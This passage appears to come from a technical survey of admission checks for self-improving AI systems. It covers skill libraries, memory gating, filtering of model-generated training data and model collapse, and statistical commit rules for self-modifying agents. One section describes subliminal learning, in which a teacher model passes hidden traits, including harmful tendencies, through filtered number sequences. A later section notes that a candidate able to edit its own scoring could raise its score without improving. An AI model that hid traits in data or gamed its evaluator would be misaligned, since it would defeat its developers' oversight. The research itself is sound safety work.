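This version produces four repairs and three regressions, a net gain of 1, so it fails even though it raises the number of correct answers from 25 to 26. The three regressions all involve stations with missing readings. The next version includes an instruction to look for missing readings first, and it produces seven repairs and one regression. The system admits this version because its net gain is 6.

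The separate counts of repairs and regressions help the model revise the skill, but the decision depends only on the difference between them. A version with 15 repairs and 13 regressions would also pass in this example. The rule also gives every task the same weight, so a skill that fixed ten badly formatted dates and caused one wrong payment would have a net gain of 9. If some failures are much more serious than others, the operator has to give them more weight or set a separate limit on them.

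Small checks are also easy to pass by luck. If 30 tasks are available, only nine are left for the check, and a skill needs a net gain of only two to pass. Suppose a useless skill changes the results of four of the nine tasks at random. It passes if at least three of the four changes are repairs, which happens with probability 5/16, or about 31%. Choosing the best of several versions on the same nine tasks makes a lucky pass even more likely.

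The check lets some harmful skills through. On a chemical-yield prediction benchmark with 30 tasks for learning and checking combined, an admitted skill reduced Mistral-Nemo's accuracy on new tasks from 43.3% to 20.0%, with three repairs and ten regressions. A larger check doesn't prevent this if the later tasks differ from those used for learning and checking. The simulated household benchmark had 500 tasks for learning and checking, but the skill admitted for Llama-3.1-8B produced 51 repairs and 57 regressions on 255 tasks of unfamiliar kinds.

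In 80 comparisons on new tasks, the pass rate rose in 50, stayed the same in 25 and fell in only five. The unchanged cases include those in which the system rejected every version of a skill and the agent worked without one.

Producing one skill this way cost about $8.20 on average, including the learning runs and the writing. With 150 tasks available, the agent makes 150 attempts without a skill and up to 360 attempts with one, because each of eight versions may need 45 attempts. If the agent uses the skill in 1,000 later tasks, the cost is less than one cent per task. But an agent like the one in *SkillCraft* can write a new skill after any task and may use it only a few times, so spending $8 on each skill would probably cost more than it saves.

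### Checking the evidence behind a skill

Checking where a skill came from takes less work than running it. Chalef and colleagues at Zep, a company that sells memory systems for agents, describe its service for learning skills from customers' agents. They consider it impractical to test candidate skills, because this would require a safe copy of each customer's application and access to its tools. The service's standard checks use the evidence behind a skill instead, though customers can also run their own tests and make admission depend on the results.

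The service records each attempt at a task, its outcome, and who or what confirmed it. A new skill needs at least one success confirmed by a tool, an authorised person or an outside system such as a test suite, so an agent's own report of success isn't enough. A failed attempt and a successful retry count together as one piece of evidence.

One model then drafts the skill and cites the recorded events that support each statement. Ordinary software confirms that the cited events exist, and a second model judges whether they support the statements. Automatic scans check for private data, such as names and passwords, and for instructions that someone may have planted in a tool's output. By default, a skill that passes all these checks enters the library without human review.

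These checks can show that the steps in a skill once led to success, but not that they will work again. If an outside source had confirmed the rainfall program's first answer, the program would probably have been admitted, because the data for Leeds were complete and the total was right. The cited events would have supported every step, including the one that counts missing days as dry.

Skills made this way can still be useful. Chalef and colleagues had a strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, attempt the tasks in three benchmarks, then compiled skills from its confirmed successes. Three cheaper models attempted the same tasks with and without the skills. The skills raised the pass rate in all 26 combinations of model, benchmark and reasoning effort, by 4.5 to 18.8 points.

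Most of the gain came from tasks the strong model had solved. On a banking benchmark, pass rates rose by 17.0 points on tasks the strong model had passed in all four attempts and by only 0.6 points on tasks it had never passed. The skills for that benchmark also contained the names of tools that agents otherwise had to look up, which may account for some of the improvement. The results show that a cheaper model can benefit from repeating a stronger model's work, but they don't isolate the effect of the admission checks, because the baseline agents had no skills.

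### Removing the check

Researchers can measure what a check contributes by removing it and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. In 12 runs, SkillGLoW accepted 19 revised libraries and rejected seven. By the final round, the libraries it had kept scored 14.7 points higher than the agents did without skills. That round's candidates averaged 9.6 points above the same baseline, so admitting every candidate would have reduced the gain by about 5 points.

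Those candidates were still better than nothing on average. A library can be worth rejecting because the current one is better, even if it would have been a good addition to an empty store. The faulty share p therefore tends to rise as a library improves, since each new candidate has to beat a better one. On software repair, SkillGLoW admitted the first revised library and rejected the second for all three models.

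A check that used only the scores available when the system assembled the libraries, before the agent had used them, would have taken less work but accepted four of the seven rejected libraries. One of these, on a mathematics benchmark, scored 0.283 at assembly but only 0.151 when the agent used it.

SkillGen's results are similar. On a coding benchmark, it rejected a skill that would have cut one model's accuracy from 25.3% to 16.0% and another that would have cut a different model's from 83.3% to 80.7%. Skills didn't improve steadily with repeated revision. The eighth version was on average 3.1 points worse than no skill, while the best version up to that point was 8.1 points better. The 8.1-point gain is somewhat inflated, because Ma and colleagues chose the best version on the same tasks they used to measure it.

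CoEvoSkills shows a much larger effect, with its success rate falling from 71.1% to 41.1% when its verifier was removed. But besides accepting or rejecting skills, the verifier writes statements that a good attempt should satisfy, judges attempts against them and sends a diagnosis back to the model that writes the skills. Removing the verifier also removes this feedback, so the 30-point fall doesn't show how much the system gains from keeping bad skills out.

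EvoSkill has a less strict admission rule. It keeps several candidates (three in Ma and colleagues' version) and admits a new one if it beats the weakest of them on a fixed set of tasks. This preserves some variety, since a candidate doesn't have to beat the best one immediately. Ma and colleagues found larger average gains with SkillGen than with EvoSkill, CoEvoSkills and two other systems, but they had to adapt the others to produce a single skill each. The systems also write skills in different ways, so the comparison doesn't show which admission rule is better.

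### Removing later maintenance

*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that maintains skills after admission. It merges duplicate skills, repairs failing ones and retires those that agents seldom use. It also adds *validators*, which check a skill's output, and *adapters*, which convert one skill's output into the form another needs. When the researchers removed this maintenance, success on simulated household tasks fell from 79.5% to 71.9%. A full maintenance pass over 2,000 skills took less than a second and needed few or no calls to a language model.

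The results of removing individual parts are harder to explain:

| Part removed | Success with 200 skills |
|---|---|
| None | 79.5% |
| All maintenance of the library | 71.9% |
| Merging duplicates | 71.9% |
| Retiring little-used skills | 73.2% |
| Repairing skills | 55.9% |
| Adding validators | 38.0% |
| Adding adapters | 13.2% |

Removing only the adapters did far more damage than removing all the maintenance, which was supposed to include them. This is probably because SkillOps also repairs skills and inserts validators and adapters while it plans a task, so removing one of these functions may have disabled it during both maintenance and planning. If so, the 71.9% figure gives the best available estimate of what library maintenance contributes, and the three lowest figures mostly reflect the loss of these functions during planning.

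The 200 skills were also curated and hadn't been deliberately damaged, so they may have had fewer faults to repair than a library that an agent had built up over months. When Song and colleagues gave the maintained library to seven other agents, the agents' success rates rose by 0 to 2.9 points. Agents that relied heavily on searching the library gained most, probably because they had fewer duplicates to search through.

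AutoRefine, another system that learns from its own attempts, provides similar evidence. According to second-hand figures, its performance fell from 35.6% to 31.1% without maintenance, and its store grew to 4.5 times the size.

CoEvoSkills lost 30 points without its verifier, and AutoRefine lost 4.5 points without maintenance. This doesn't show that checking first matters more, because the systems differ in too many other ways. Li warns against ranking results from different papers, since the model, the tools, the amount of text the model can read and the scoring method often all change together. Li's survey concludes that admission and repair both matter repeatedly.

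Each experiment also removes one practice from a system designed around it. Maintenance may find few faults where admission is strict, but a system that admits everything may depend heavily on it. To rank the two practices, researchers would have to run the same agent on the same tasks with neither practice, with each one alone, and with both. Each version would also need the same budget, because money saved on checks could pay for more repairs.

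Admission checks and repair sometimes overlap. SkillOps maintains some existing skills by adding a validator, which then checks every later output. Zep's service checks skills before admission and also changes their search ranking according to later results. The citations that support its admission check also help with repair. If somebody deletes the record of an attempt, every skill that cites it becomes unavailable immediately and the service schedules a repair.

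### Checking memories when they are written

A memory system can check a record when an agent writes it or when another task retrieves it. A March 2026 study compared the two. Checking records when they are written, known as *write-time gating*, gave 100% accuracy. Filtering them at retrieval gave 93.8%, as did doing both.

These differences are too small to show which method is better. A score of 93.8% could come from a test with as few as 16 questions, 15 of them answered correctly, and the whole gap would then be one answer. Even a perfect score on 16 questions is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 80 questions, the gap would be five answers. If two equally good methods made five errors between them, one method would make all five about 6% of the time. The study is a reason to try write-time gating, but not to abandon filtering at retrieval.

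The combined result may also be chance, but there is a plausible reason a second filter might not help. Suppose that each filter catches 80% of faulty records and rejects 10% of sound ones, and that their mistakes are independent. Together they catch 96% of the faulty records but reject 19% of the sound ones. The second filter is worth adding only if the extra faulty records it catches would do more harm than losing the extra sound records it rejects. The same condition applies to the first filter, but the second receives a smaller share of faulty records because the first has already removed most of them.

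The two filters also use different information. Filtering when a record is written can use the record's source and what the agent was doing, while filtering at retrieval can use what the next task needs and whether the record has become outdated. If a policy is correct when saved in January but revoked in June, only the retrieval filter can catch the problem and withhold the policy. It may still miss a conclusion that an agent drew from the policy and saved separately.

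### Relevance and rarely needed entries

When a system stores a record of a past event, the check often concerns whether the record will be needed, rather than its quality. A skill can give bad results, but the only doubt about an accurate record that a customer asked for a delivery on Tuesday is whether anyone will need it. A system that keeps only "important" records is predicting future tasks, and no test of the record can show whether the prediction is right. Li's survey lists the available checks for stored episodes as "indirect".

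The harm from a wrong guess also varies more than for skills. If the system discards the delivery request, the customer may have to repeat it. If it discards an allergy mentioned once in a long conversation, the result could be fatal. It is usually safer to check a record's source, its accuracy and any private data in it at admission, and to judge its relevance at retrieval, when there is a question to compare it with. The system then keeps more records, so retrieval has to be good enough to find the right one.

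Skills that agents rarely need have a similar problem. When SkillGen checks a skill on 45 tasks, its rule requires a net gain of at least three tasks. Suppose a skill perfectly handles a situation that arises in one task out of 100 and that the agent always gets wrong without help, and the skill has no effect on other tasks. The chance that at least three of the 45 tasks involve that situation is about 1%, so the check will almost certainly reject the skill.

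Adding more randomly chosen tasks would be inefficient, partly because the required gain rises with the number of tasks. It would be better to test the skill on the kind of task it is meant for, and to use a smaller sample of other tasks to check that it doesn't interfere with them. The operator may have to construct suitable tasks, for example by deleting readings from complete rainfall data.

Zep instead admits a skill after a single confirmed success. Chalef and colleagues argue that some procedures run so rarely that waiting for more evidence would leave agents without them for a long time. To limit the risk that the procedure worked only in that one case, the skill must not contain identifiers from the original task, applies only to the tools and settings that appear in the evidence, and starts with a lower weight in searches.

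The service calculates this weight as

w = (k · n/(n + 1) + s) / (k + t)

where n is the number of separate tasks that support the skill, t the number of later uses with a confirmed result and s the number of those that succeeded. The constant k determines how quickly later results outweigh the original evidence. If k is 4, a new skill with one supporting task has a weight of 0.50, and one with three supporting tasks has a weight of 0.75. If the first skill then fails twice, its weight falls to 0.33. If it succeeds twice, the weight rises to 0.67.

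The search multiplies this weight by a score for how well the skill's description matches the request, so a rarely used skill can still come first when it fits the task closely. The weight doesn't prevent a skill's first failure, so this approach suits skills whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to see. The operator can require a person to approve a skill that sends payments, or quarantine it until it passes a test.

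Later maintenance can remove rarely used skills too. A scheduled job in Zep's service can retire a skill that has only one supporting task if agents don't use it, which could remove a procedure needed only once a year, such as closing the annual accounts. SkillOps is safer because it retires a rarely used skill only if the library contains a duplicate.

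## Filtering model-generated training data

A training example, unlike a skill, must be checked before a model learns from it, because deleting it later doesn't change the model. Developers increasingly use a model to write the examples. The model answers many questions, a verifier selects the answers that look right, and the next model trains on those. Rejecting a good example does little harm, because the model can write another, but there may be millions of examples, too many for anyone to read.

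### What happens without a filter

If developers train each new model on the output of the previous one, quality and variety gradually decline. Shumailov and colleagues called this *model collapse* in the best-known study of it, published in 2024. The first model learns from real data and generates a dataset. The second learns only from that dataset and generates another, and so on. Each dataset is a limited sample, so it differs by chance from what the model would produce on average, and the next model learns those chance differences as if they were real.

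Suppose a model has to learn only the average length of customers' messages. Real messages vary with a standard deviation of 50 words, and the first model is trained on 100 of them, so its average is typically wrong by about 5 words (50/√100). It then writes 100 messages with the same spread, and a second model trained only on those adds its own independent error of about 5 words. If the chain continues this way, the typical total error grows with the square root of the number of models, so the 25th model is typically wrong by about 25 words (5 × √25).

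Training on model-generated data also reduces variety. If one message in 1,000 mentions a rare complaint, a sample of 1,000 generated messages has a 37% chance of containing none. If it contains none, a model that only reproduces its training data will never mention the complaint, and neither will later models trained on its output.

*Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work by Xu and colleagues to describe model collapse as a random walk away from the truth. Generating more data in each round makes the steps smaller. But to prevent collapse this way, the amount per round has to grow faster than the number of rounds, which soon becomes impractical.

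Keeping the original data works better. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models did not collapse when generated data accumulated alongside real data instead of replacing it. In the example, the 25th model would train on 100 real messages and 2,400 generated ones. The newest batch is a twenty-fifth of the data, so its chance error moves the average only a twenty-fifth as far. The typical error is then 6.3 words instead of 25, and it never exceeds 6.5 no matter how many rounds follow.

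Other results are less favourable. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an analysis by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists even when developers mix real and generated data, and suggests that each round may need fresh real data. Part of the disagreement may arise because collapse has no agreed definition. For example, an error that stops growing at 6.4 words is under control, but still worse than the 5-word error of the model trained only on real messages.

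*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse mainly to the gradual loss of information about the real data. Keeping the old data preserves that information but doesn't add to it. A verifier can add new information if it can recognise correct answers that the model doesn't reliably give.

### A filter in numbers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. The verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so it keeps 540 right answers and 80 wrong ones. This leaves 62% of the original answers and raises the share that are right from 60% to 87%. If the verifier accepted 50% of the wrong answers, it would keep 200 of them, and the share of right answers would still rise to 73%.

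Losing 60 right answers hardly matters here. To end up with 1,000 examples, the developer has to generate about 1,610 answers, which may take only a few more minutes of computing.

But the 87% is an average, and the remaining errors may all be the same kind. Suppose 100 of the questions concern months with missing readings. The model usually counts the missing days as dry, as the faulty rainfall program did, and gets 80 of these questions wrong. Its other 320 errors are addition mistakes. The verifier adds up the recorded readings again, so it catches every addition mistake but accepts every answer that counts missing days as dry.

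| | Complete months | Months with missing readings | All months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers generated | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Right before filtering | 580 (64%) | 20 (20%) | 600 (60%) |
| Answers kept | 522 | 98 | 620 |
| Right after filtering | 522 (100%) | 18 (18%) | 540 (87%) |

The verifier still accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, but a model trained on this data will probably learn to count missing days as dry. Filtering raised that error's share of the data from 8% to 13% because it removed so many other answers. If the next model makes the error every time, the following round will contain no right answers about months with missing days for the verifier to accept.

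### When an imperfect verifier is good enough

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, derive a condition for a useful verifier. Let p again be the faulty share, φ the chance that the verifier keeps a right answer, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Training on the filtered data succeeds if

p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

This is the same as (1 − p)·φ > p·ψ, which means that more than half of the answers kept are right. Without a filter, φ and ψ are equal, so training succeeds as long as fewer than 50% of the answers are wrong. The first rainfall verifier raises this limit to 82%, the weaker one to 64%, and a perfect verifier to 100%.

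The proof concerns a simple two-class classifier trained on unlimited generated data. The trained classifier matches the best possible one below the limit but learns the exact opposite of the correct labels above it. The change is abrupt because the classifier fits one simple rule to all the data, and with enough examples, the majority of them determines that rule.

A flexible model can learn different rules for different kinds of question, so it makes sense to apply the condition to each kind separately. On questions about months with missing readings, the verifier keeps 90% of the right answers and all of the wrong ones, so it meets the condition only if the model gets less than 47% of these questions wrong. The model gets 80% wrong, so the verifier fails on this kind, even though it easily passes on the whole set.

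Feng and colleagues also trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices. An answer counted as right if it was within 1% of the true values. After 200,000 training examples, the model's first answer was right 20% of the time. When it produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was right 60% of the time, but the candidate to which it assigned the highest probability was right only 19% of the time.

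They then trained new models on up to 10 million generated answers. Without a filter, even 10 million answers produced a worse model than the original model that generated them. Filtering with a perfect verifier produced a model with nearly twice the original model's accuracy. Other verifiers kept every right answer but also accepted a fixed share of wrong ones, chosen at random. With these, the new model outperformed the original once the limit in the formula reached about 0.65, where the verifier still accepted about 54% of wrong answers.

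Feng and colleagues regard this as close to what their theorem predicts. But about 80% of the original model's answers were wrong, so by the formula the limit should have been 0.8. At 0.65, only about a third of the answers kept were right. Training probably succeeded anyway because many of the wrong answers were close, with about 67% of the model's first answers within 2% of the true values. The condition may therefore be too strict for tasks in which an answer can be nearly right. The verifiers made their mistakes at random, so the experiment doesn't test a verifier that misses the same kind of error every time.

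A second experiment used news summaries. The researchers trained Llama-2, a language model, on about 38,000 articles with summaries written by people, then had it summarise all 307,000 articles in the collection. They compared three ways of choosing which summaries to train on:

- A perfect verifier kept the summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Training on the best 12.5% produced a better model than training on all the human-written summaries. However, the researchers also graded the models by shared words, which favours this method.
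- Llama-3, a newer model that wrote better summaries, kept those it considered most probable. This worked about as well as choosing at random.
- Llama-2 kept those of its own summaries that it considered most probable, and the resulting model was better than the original.

A developer therefore can't assume that a stronger model makes a better verifier. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 picked examples that were easy to learn from, and that the additional articles supplied new information. Their formula was a better guide to a verifier's usefulness than the verifier's own skill at writing summaries, and a developer can calculate it before training. The calculation requires a sample of answers whose correctness the developer already knows, and the sample should include every kind of question that matters.

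### Where repeated filtering ends

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a verifier whose mistakes are systematic. The model must learn coefficients θ* that relate inputs to a result. The verifier has its own estimate of them, θ_c, and accepts a generated result if it is close enough to what θ_c predicts. The distance between θ_c and θ* is the verifier's *bias*.

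After one round of generating, filtering and retraining, the expected squared error has three parts:

error = synthetic variance + verification variance + (verification bias)²

Synthetic variance comes from the limited number of generated examples and shrinks as the developer adds more. Verification variance is the chance error left over from the first model, which had limited real data. Filtering reduces this variance by removing results far from the verifier's estimate. Verification bias is the error the filter introduces by pulling the model towards θ_c instead of θ*. One round helps if the reduction in variance outweighs the added bias. In simulations with 100 real and 800 generated examples, filtering reduced the error when the verifier's bias was small and increased it when the bias was large.

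Over many rounds, the influence of the original data fades and the model approaches θ_c. A stricter verifier only speeds this up. Suppose the true value of a coefficient is 10, the verifier's estimate is 9, and each round halves the model's distance from 9. A model that starts at 7 moves to 8, then 8.5, and ends near 9, so its error falls from 3 to about 1. A better model that starts at 10.5 moves to 9.75, and its error falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The next round takes it to 9.375, which raises its error to 0.625, and it also ends near 9. The second model's developer should have stopped after one round, but a test that used the same verifier would have shown steady improvement.

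The model settles at the verifier's estimate only if the amount of accepted data grows from round to round. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Spend Wisely* that random error can keep the model from reaching the highest verifier score when the amount stays constant, while growing amounts allow it to converge to that score. Accepting more data in later rounds doesn't remove the verifier's bias, because the model is still optimized for the verifier's score.

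Yi and colleagues tested their predictions on a model that generates handwritten digits. They trained it on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. A verifier trained on 60,000 real images kept the most realistic 10% for each digit. The best result scored 21.2 on a standard measure of distance from real images (lower is better), compared with 17.6 for a model trained directly on all 60,000. Without a filter, the images deteriorated badly. With weaker verifiers, they stopped improving early or even got worse.

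Much of this improvement came from the 60,000 images, which influenced the model through the verifier's choices. The verifier also rejected too many hard-to-draw digits, so the output lost some variety. In a test on news summaries, the model trained with filtering improved early, then plateaued over 15 rounds. The model trained without filtering stayed near its original score, so a lack of filtering doesn't always cause collapse within 15 rounds.

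### Which questions survive the filter

A perfectly accurate verifier can also leave a poor training set. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (October 2026), Sheen and Zhou analysed a problem similar to Yi and colleagues', but with a verifier that measures each answer's error exactly and accepts the answer if the error is no larger than a threshold δ. Each generated answer contains the model's own error plus some deliberate random variation, like the randomness in how a language model picks its words.

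Suppose the model's rainfall total for one month is 8 mm too low, and the verifier accepts answers within 2 mm of the truth. An answer then passes only if random variation raises it by 6 to 10 mm. This almost never happens if the variation has a standard deviation of 1 mm. It happens in about 12% of attempts if the standard deviation is 10 mm, and in less than 2% if it is 100 mm.

Sheen and Zhou found that the final error was lowest at an intermediate level of variation. With too little variation, answers pass the filter only on questions the model already handles well, so the next model learns almost nothing new. With too much variation, few answers pass, and those that do are less informative.

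Whether a stricter threshold helps depends partly on which coefficients training can change. When training can change all of them and the variation is large enough, halving the threshold reduces the error inherited from the first model about sixteenfold. When training can change only some, as when a developer trains an adapter, the final error can fall and then rise as the threshold tightens. It rises because the fixed coefficients keep causing errors, and a tighter threshold leaves fewer accepted examples to average them out.

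They also tried this on real data, with a model that scores how similar two sentences are. They trained it on 2,048 pairs and then on its own scores for 32,000 more, keeping only those close enough to human scores. An intermediate threshold gave the best results whether training changed all the coefficients or only half of them. The human scores are not exact, which may partly explain why the strictest thresholds did worse.

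In the earlier rainfall data, a perfect verifier would keep 580 answers about complete months and only 20 about months with missing readings. Every answer would be right, but the harder questions would make up 3% of the data instead of 10%. The developer can correct this by generating several answers to each hard question. At a 20% success rate, a right answer takes five attempts on average.

According to this analysis, a useful filter must also accept examples that cover the questions on which the model needs to improve. The analysis doesn't weaken Yi and colleagues' warning about bias, because it concerns an exact verifier, which has no bias.

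### A trait hidden in numbers

All these filters judge whether an answer is right. In work first released in 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can also pass on a trait through data that contains no wrong answers and no reference to the trait. They called this *subliminal learning*. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated one of the experiments:

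1. Researchers give a model, the teacher, a trait, for example by instructing it to love pandas.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random numbers.
3. A filter removes any continuation that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. A second copy of the original model, the student, trains on 10,000 of the remaining continuations.
5. A control student trains on numbers from a copy without the trait.
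6. The researchers ask both students neutral questions, such as which animal they like best.

In many cases, the student names the teacher's favourite animal much more often than the control does. Cloud and colleagues found similar effects when the training data was computer code or written reasoning, and when the trait was a tendency towards harmful behaviour. Van der Weijden and colleagues extended the work to politicians and found that the student named Donald Trump in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control.

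They also trained a simple classifier to tell the teacher's numbers from the control's. It scored 0.53, where 0.50 is chance. A verifier that read the examples one by one would have no apparent reason to reject any of them.

The student in these experiments starts from the same base model as the teacher, and Cloud and colleagues did not observe the effect when the base models differed. This is probably because the trait slightly changes the teacher's weights or internal activity, which alters the numbers it writes, and training on those numbers pushes a student with the same starting weights in the same direction. The risk is therefore greatest when a model learns from its own earlier output. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also used a shared base model in all its experiments, and notes that transfer between different models would be closer to how developers usually train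 one model on another's output.

Later work has found the effect in more settings but also shown that it is unreliable. It was strong in the model Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. With Qwen, some students became less likely to name the teacher's animal. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that an animal preference passed to the student in all eight new tasks, and presents a method that can identify and prevent the transfer without harming performance. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found transfer through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text despite aggressive filtering, but the effect was strong for only two of five traits, and the experiments used one small model.

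Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on training with LoRA, a common method for training adapters. An adapter's *rank* determines how much it can change the model. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when training could change all the weights. If this holds generally, a developer could avoid the problem by training the whole model. But Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't publish the details of the training method it offered them.

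Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers when the researchers tested it with the prompt used in its training, but in only 0.9% with a different one. The rate before training was 8.9%, so a developer who tested the student only with the different prompt would have concluded that training had reduced its preference for wolves.

A verifier might also pass on its own traits. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a judge model score a student's answers and trained the student to produce higher-scoring ones. The student acquired the judge's trait from the scores alone in 17 of 48 experimental conditions. Two other conditions failed a validity test, and the rest did not establish a transfer.

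Premise 4 therefore holds for generated training data in a limited form. A filter that takes little compute and accepts a fifth of the wrong answers can be enough to make a model improve rather than deteriorate. But the model will tend to repeat the errors the filter accepts and may acquire some of the verifier's preferences, so the developer should also test the trained model before it replaces the current one. The test should use the system prompts the model will have in use, and questions and a verifier that were not used for filtering.

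## Controlling error over many admissions

Testing a trained model before it replaces the current one covers a single admission. A persistent system repeats this decision for every new model, skill or prompt. A check that works well for one candidate can still fail over many, and the fifth premise requires it to work reliably over the whole series.

Suppose a check wrongly accepts 5% of candidates that improve nothing, and 40 such candidates arrive. If the results are independent, the chance that the check rejects all 40 is 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%. The chance that it wrongly accepts at least one is therefore 87%, and the expected number of wrong acceptances is two. If half of the 40 were real improvements, the chance of wrongly accepting at least one of the other 20 would still be 64%. An agent that proposes one change a day produces 40 candidates in less than six weeks.

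### Reusing a test set

Testing many candidates on the same questions adds a second problem, because the highest score tends to overstate that candidate's true success rate. Suppose an operator tests 20 versions of a skill on the same 100 questions. Every version has a true success rate of 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Chance gives the scores a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will score about 79% on average, but it would average 70% on 100 new questions. Each version's score is a fair estimate, and the error comes from picking the highest. In practice, versions of one skill tend to fail on the same questions, which makes the gap smaller.

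The gap can grow again if the agent sees the results and uses them to write the next version, because it may keep changes that help only on those 100 questions. SkillGen, for example, writes up to eight versions of a skill, and its reserved tasks are fresh only for the first version.

To avoid this, the operator can use one set of questions to choose the best version and a new set to decide whether to admit it. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for admitting changes to an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and code around a fixed model. The rule's guarantee holds only if the validation data is fresh and independent.

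### Change only on proof

Another way to prevent errors from accumulating is to require a proof for every change. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code and its goal, such as maximising total expected reward. It then searches for a proof that making a particular rewrite now would serve the goal better than continuing to search for another. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite is globally optimal.

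If the axioms are true, such a program never falsely accepts a change, however many it considers. But the proofs are hard to find. For example, nobody knows what axioms would let us prove that another week of training will make a language model more accurate.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, a paper they revised in 2026, replace the proof with statistical evidence and limit the chance of ever making a wrong commit. A commit counts as wrong if the candidate's true average gain is zero or negative. Each attempt has five steps:

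1. The system proposes one or more candidates and may screen them on development data.
2. It selects one and freezes it, along with the incumbent, the scoring rule and the statistical test.
3. It numbers the attempt and reserves a share of the error budget before it sees any results.
4. The candidate and the incumbent attempt the same newly drawn tasks. Each task counts +1 if only the candidate succeeds, −1 if only the incumbent does, and 0 otherwise. The system commits the candidate only if these differences pass the test.
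5. It records the outcome, and the next proposal starts from whichever version is now in use. A failed or interrupted attempt still uses up its share of the budget.

The error budget δ is the highest acceptable chance of making even one wrong commit over the system's whole life. Attempt number k gets the share

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

This share is the maximum allowed chance that the test passes a candidate that brings no improvement. If δ is 0.05, the first attempt gets 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first n shares add up to δ·[1 − 1/(n + 1)], which is always less than δ.

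The proof uses the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate chances:

P(any wrong commit) ≤ P(wrong at attempt 1) + P(wrong at attempt 2) + … ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … ≤ δ

For the 40 useless candidates, the chance of any wrong commit is now at most 4.9% instead of 87%. The attempts don't have to be independent, so the agent can use earlier results to design later candidates. But each test has to be valid given everything that came before it, so it needs new evidence. If the scoring rule also stays the same, there is at least a 95% chance that every commit is a real improvement on that score.

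An operator who keeps looking at the results and stops when they look good also raises the error rate. Wu and colleagues therefore include a test that remains valid under constant checking. The system starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets a fifth of its money on the candidate in every pair. Its money is multiplied by 1.2 when only the candidate succeeds and by 0.8 when only the incumbent does. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The system can therefore commit as soon as it has 20 units at a level of 0.05, or 2,200 units at the stricter level used for the tenth attempt.

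The guarantee also requires a protected evaluator. A candidate may change the model, its training or its task code, but not the scoring, the test data, the test itself or the record of the budget. A Gödel machine has no such boundary. *2006* (2007), a history of AI, notes that it could rewrite itself in a way that destroys its own proof searcher, because it would first have proved the rewrite worthwhile. When the evidence is statistical rather than a proof, a candidate that could edit the scoring could raise its score without improving. Restarting the system must not reset the attempt number, because the same budget would then be used twice.

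### How much evidence the budget requires

For a test with a fixed number of pairs n, Wu and colleagues give a sufficient sample size:

n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

Here μ is the candidate's true gain and β is the chance of missing it. A gain of 0.05 means five more successes per 100 tasks. The table gives the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gain (β = 0.2).

| Test | Level | Pairs for a gain of 0.05 | Pairs for a gain of 0.10 |
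|---|---|---|---|
| Single test, no budget | 0.05 | 7,200 | 1,800 |
| Attempt 1 | 0.025 | 8,100 | 2,000 |
| Attempt 10 | 0.00045 | 13,100 | 3,300 |
| Attempt 40 | 0.00003 | 16,200 | 4,000 |
| Attempt 1,000 | 0.00000005 | 23,100 | 5,800 |

The number of pairs needed grows slowly with the number of attempts. The tenth attempt needs 1.8 times as many pairs as a single test, and the thousandth needs 3.2 times as many. The size of the gain matters much more, since detecting a gain of 0.01 would take about 180,000 pairs even in a single test. An operator who plans exactly 40 attempts can divide the error budget equally among them, so that each needs about 11,900 pairs.

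The formula allows for the noisiest possible results, so a more exact test needs far fewer pairs if the two versions seldom differ. Suppose a candidate fixes 7.5% of tasks and breaks 2.5%, a net gain of 0.05. A test that counts only the tasks where the versions differ needs roughly 300 pairs at a level of 0.05 and 700 at the tenth attempt. That is practical for a short automated test, but still many times more than the 45 tasks in the SkillGen example.

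### Results with and without the budget

Wu and colleagues tried the rule on a program that calculates integrals numerically. The program has seven settings for how finely it divides the range of integration, and its score is the share of 36 integrals it solves within a given error tolerance. In each of 40 rounds, a candidate changes the setting by one or two steps. Screening compares the candidate and the incumbent on eight tasks, and a candidate that looks better goes on to a test with up to 1,024 pairs. The researchers ran each policy 2,000 times at each of two error tolerances.

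| Error tolerance | Policy | Runs with a wrong commit | Final score | Pairs per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 0.001 | Separate tests at level 0.05 | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
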